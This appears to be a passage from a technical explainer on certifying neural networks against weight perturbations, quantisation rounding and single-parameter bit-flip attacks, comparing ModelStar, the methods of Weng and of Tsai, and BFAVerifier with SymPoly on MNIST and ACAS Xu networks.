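Weng, Zhao and colleagues computed certified ranges for weights before ModelStar, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020). They adapted a bound-propagation method that encloses the network's output between linear functions. Tsai and colleagues instead bounded how far the gap between two labels' scores can shrink.

The small network shows how a star set can prove more than a pair of lines. Suppose the network fails only if label 1 wins outright, which makes the true limit for the hidden layer 5/7. At δ = 0.5, the first neuron is always off and z2 ranges from −1.5 to 5.5. Label 1 can't win, because h2 is never negative. The triangle includes the constraint h2 ≥ 0, so the star set proves the property. A method that bounds h2 from below by one line α·z2, with a fixed positive slope, gets a negative lower bound and fails,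 as it does for every δ above 2/7.

Tuning the slope to α = 0 would fix this example. auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library inside α,β-CROWN, supports such tuning and, according to Ladner and colleagues, works on general computation graphs. In such a graph, weights can be uncertain just as inputs can, and the library can bound both. The product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain neuron then needs its own relaxation. The annual competition doesn't test how well this works, because every instance uses a fixed network.

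### Rounding the weights of a digit classifier

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested ModelStar on an MNIST classifier with five hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 neurons. For each of 100 fixed test images, they let all the weights in one layer vary at a time. They state the size of a change as a percentage of the layer's *weight range*, the difference between its largest and smallest weight.

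This measure also applies to rounding. With n bits, neighbouring levels are about 1/2ⁿ of the range apart, and rounding moves a weight by at most half of that. The largest error is 0.049% of the range for 10 bits, 0.098% for 9, 0.195% for 8 and 0.391% for 7. The test ranges of 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% cover these four cases. The table shows how many of the 100 images each method certified, according to VeriVITAL's NNV tutorial, *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)*. It includes two larger ranges for the output layer.

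| Layer that may change | Size of change | ModelStar | Weng and colleagues | Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.2% | 69 | 13 | 0 |
| Fifth | 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 89 |
| Fifth | 0.2% | 92 | 41 | 12 |
| Output | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Output | 1% | 83 | 83 | 83 |

The methods agree on the output layer because no ReLU follows it. ModelStar does better when the uncertainty has to pass through ReLUs, and its advantage is largest in the fourth layer at 0.2%. At that size, the other 31 images are undecided, so rounding may or may not change their labels.

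In a separate test with 200 images, Zubair and colleagues changed all 802,816 weights of the first layer by up to 0.03% of the layer's range. ModelStar certified 189 images, and the older method of Weng and colleagues certified 52. Zubair and colleagues wrote their own version of the older method because its code was not available. The two methods took similar times on the early layers, but the older one was faster on the later layers. The tests on the first layer stopped at 0.05%, a quarter of what is needed to cover 8-bit rounding.

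A range also allows every weight to move in the most harmful direction at once, which almost never happens with rounding. If a neuron adds up 1,024 errors of equal size and random sign, the total is typically about 32 times a single error, but the worst case is 1,024 times. Many undecided images may therefore keep their labels under real 8-bit rounding.

For a single image, a developer who already has the rounded weights can simply run the rounded network and check the label. The certificate is more useful when nobody knows the final weights in advance, as with analog chips, where it shows how precisely the manufacturer must set each weight. Tumlin and colleagues note that ModelStar handles rounding errors in the weights but doesn't yet model fixed-point arithmetic, in which a quantised chip also rounds during the calculation.

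### Larger networks and convolutional layers

ModelStar can handle individual layers of much larger networks, but only for very small changes. The first fully connected layer of VGG19 has about 103 million weights. For changes of up to 0.01% of the weights' range, which is less than the error from 12-bit rounding, ModelStar certified 15 of 20 images, while the method of Weng and colleagues certified 8. For changes of up to 1%, the analysis took an average of two hours per image.

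On a convolutional MNIST classifier, the effect of merging generators is visible. Zubair and colleagues looked for the largest change at which ModelStar certified all 20 test images:

| Convolutional layer | Weights | Neurons | Generators merged? | Largest fully certified change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 6,272 | No | 0.5% |
| Second | 1,152 | 3,136 | No | 0.2% |
| Third | 4,608 | 1,568 | Yes | about 0.05% |
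| Fourth | 18,432 | 3,136 | Yes | about 0.04% |
| Fifth | 73,728 | 6,272 | Yes | about 0.03% |

Later layers should be easier to verify because fewer ReLUs follow them. Zubair and colleagues attribute the sudden drop at the third layer mainly to merging, so the drop reflects the method at least as much as the network's real sensitivity to weight changes.

They also tested an ACAS Xu network, but used only one input per safety rule, the midpoint of the rule's input range. A certificate for this input shows that the advice stays acceptable at that point, but not that the rule holds for the other inputs, even with unchanged weights. A star set can represent a range of inputs, but multiplying uncertain inputs by uncertain weights again gives products of unknowns.

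### Several layers at once

The same products appear when two layers change. Let all eight weights of the small network vary by up to 0.1. At (3, 4) the first hidden neuron is off, and h2 = 2 + a, where a lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Then

y1 = (−1 + w7)·(2 + a) = −2 − a + 2·w7 + w7·a.

ModelStar replaces the product w7·a with a new unknown between −0.07 and 0.07. Its upper bound on y1 is −2 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.07 = −1.03. But the other terms are largest when a = −0.7 and w7 = 0.1, which makes the product −0.07, so the true maximum is −1.17. The bound is sound but slightly loose, and it gets looser with each additional layer that changes. Replacing the product avoids solving the polynomial problem exactly. Wurm proved that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete when weights can repeat.

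Certifying each layer separately does not certify changes to both at once. Suppose that label 2 must lead by at least 1 and each weight may change by up to 0.2. If only the hidden layer changes, h2 is at least 0.6 and the lead is at least 1.2. If only the output layer changes, the lead is at least 3.2, so each layer passes on its own. If both change, the lead can drop to 0.6·1.6 = 0.96, which is below the required 1.

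On the MNIST classifier, Zubair and colleagues also let the weights of the third and fourth layers vary together. For some sizes of weight change, ModelStar certified all 200 images while the method of Weng and colleagues certified none. But these tests covered changes of at most 0.03% of the range of the third layer's weights, compared with up to 0.2% when only that layer varied. Even rounding to 10 bits can change a weight by 0.05% of the range, and quantising a network normally rounds every layer.

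Fine-tuning is even harder to certify against, because it changes all layers at once and can move weights far outside a certified region, as it did in the watermark tests of Bansal and colleagues.

### One flipped bit

Flipping one bit can change a weight by a large amount. Quantised networks usually store weights as whole numbers in two's complement, where the leftmost of eight bits counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The network multiplies the stored number by a fixed step to get the weight.

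Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give the example of a weight stored as 85, which is 01010101 in binary. Flipping the leftmost bit gives 11010101, or −43. The eight possible flips have these results:

| Value of the flipped bit | −128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stored number | −43 | 21 | 117 | 69 | 93 | 81 | 87 | 84 |

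In the small network, the largest hidden-layer weight is 2. Stored as an eight-bit integer, it becomes 127, and each step is 2/127, or about 0.016. This weight connects x1 to the second hidden neuron, and at (3, 4) a drop of about 2/3 switches that neuron off. Flipping the leftmost bit lowers the weight by 128 steps, or about 2.02, and flipping the next bit lowers it by about 1.01. Either flip switches the neuron off and produces a tie. Flipping the third bit lowers the weight by only about 0.50, so this flip and the five smaller ones leave label 2 ahead.

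Floating-point weights are even more vulnerable, because flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into about 2.7·10³⁷. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can almost always break floating-point networks, so they built BFAVerifier for quantised networks.

### Symbolic weights first, an exact solver second

BFAVerifier assumes that an attacker changes one weight or bias and flips at most a given number of its bits. It also allows the input to vary over a region. The simplest approach would be to verify a separate network for each possible attack. With up to four flips, an 8-bit parameter has 162 possible new values, so a network with 129,900 parameters would require about 21 million verification runs.

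BFAVerifier instead replaces the attacked parameter with a symbol that stands for an interval. For the weight stored as 85 and a single flip, it checks the interval from 21 to 117 and, separately, the value −43. It separates positive from negative values because the bounds are looser when a weight can have either sign. If the interval is too wide for a proof, it splits the interval near the middle and leaves out numbers that no flip can produce. Here the two parts would be 21 to 69 and 81 to 117.

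To bound the outputs, Zhang and colleagues developed SymPoly, an extension of a bound-propagation method called DeepPoly. Like CROWN, DeepPoly encloses each unstable ReLU between two lines, but it only considers slopes of 0 and 1 for the lower line. For example, if a neuron's incoming sum z lies between −1 and 5, DeepPoly uses the lower line h ≥ z, which allows the neuron's output h to be −1. If the outgoing weight w lies between 1 and 3, multiplying the relaxed output by the weight gives a lower bound of −3. SymPoly relaxes the ReLU and the multiplication together. Because the real h is never negative, w·h is at least h, which is at least z, so the lower bound is −1, closer to the true minimum of 0.

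If SymPoly proves the property for every parameter in turn, the network is safe against the assumed attacks. Otherwise, BFAVerifier passes the undecided parameters to the MILP solver Gurobi. The MILP lists every possible value explicitly. For the example weight and one flip, the stored number is

85 − 128·d8 − 64·d7 + 32·d6 − 16·d5 + 8·d4 − 4·d3 + 2·d2 − d1,

where each d is 0 or 1 and exactly one d across all the undecided parameters equals 1. The weight still multiplies an unknown neuron value, but a product of a 0-or-1 variable and a bounded number can be written exactly with linear inequalities. This is why the problem is only NP-complete, as Zhang and colleagues prove, while weights that vary continuously lead to harder polynomial problems. For ReLU networks, the two stages together are sound and complete, apart from time limits and rounding in the solver.

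Checking intervals is much faster than checking each flip separately. On a sample of parameters from 8-bit MNIST networks, running DeepPoly on every possible flip took about 488 GPU hours, while SymPoly with interval splitting took about 15. The two approaches proved almost the same set of parameters safe.

### How many networks survive a flip

Zhang and colleagues tested MNIST classifiers with four or eight bits per parameter, using 20 images per network. Each pixel could change by up to 0, 2 or 4, and the attacker could flip up to one, two or four bits. BFAVerifier settled all 2,160 cases on 12 small networks. The table's first row shows the 120 of these cases with 8-bit parameters, unaltered images and a single flip. The next two rows cover all combinations for two larger architectures. Each case had a one-hour limit.

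| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Proved safe | Broken by an attack | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST, one flip | 8,280 to 52,460 | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 neurons | 109,700 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 neurons | 129,900 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| ACAS Xu, 8-bit | about 13,000 | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

For the small networks in the first row, SymPoly took between 30 seconds and 6 minutes on average, and the MILP took less than a second. On the two larger architectures, SymPoly took about 12 minutes for unaltered images and 34 minutes when pixels could change. Most timeouts occurred with the widest pixel changes. With 4-bit parameters and pixel changes of up to 4, BFAVerifier settled 32 of 40 cases for one bit flip but only 24 for up to four flips. It settled more cases when the time limit was raised to four hours, mostly with proofs.

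Zhang and colleagues also tested networks with curved activation functions, using only SymPoly. It proved 347 of 360 cases for a sigmoid network and 311 for a tanh network, and the rest remain unknown.

The larger MNIST networks were more robust than most of the small ones, but size alone doesn't explain the difference. With one bit flip, the network with five layers of 50 neurons failed on all 20 images, while the one with five layers of 30 was safe on all 20.

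The ACAS Xu result is the most worrying because it suggests that a proof for fixed weights gives little protection against memory faults. The original networks were too hard for DeepPoly, so Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions and selected 55 combinations of network and safety rule that DeepPoly could prove without an attack. They tested each combination with up to one, two and four bit flips. In 133 of the 147 settled cases, changing one parameter was enough to break a rule that the intact network provably satisfied.

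For each rule, SymPoly proved on average between 98.0% and 99.9% of the parameters safe, so most random flips would still cause no violation anywhere in the tested region. The dangerous flips must be in the remaining parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only those parameters, which would take far fewer resources than protecting the whole memory.

Such protection would still cover only the assumed attack and the tested inputs, which for MNIST are small regions around 20 images per network. Another image might depend on a different parameter. Two simultaneous faults could also do damage that neither causes alone. The network with 129,900 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs to check, and Zhang and colleagues leave grouping them efficiently to future work.
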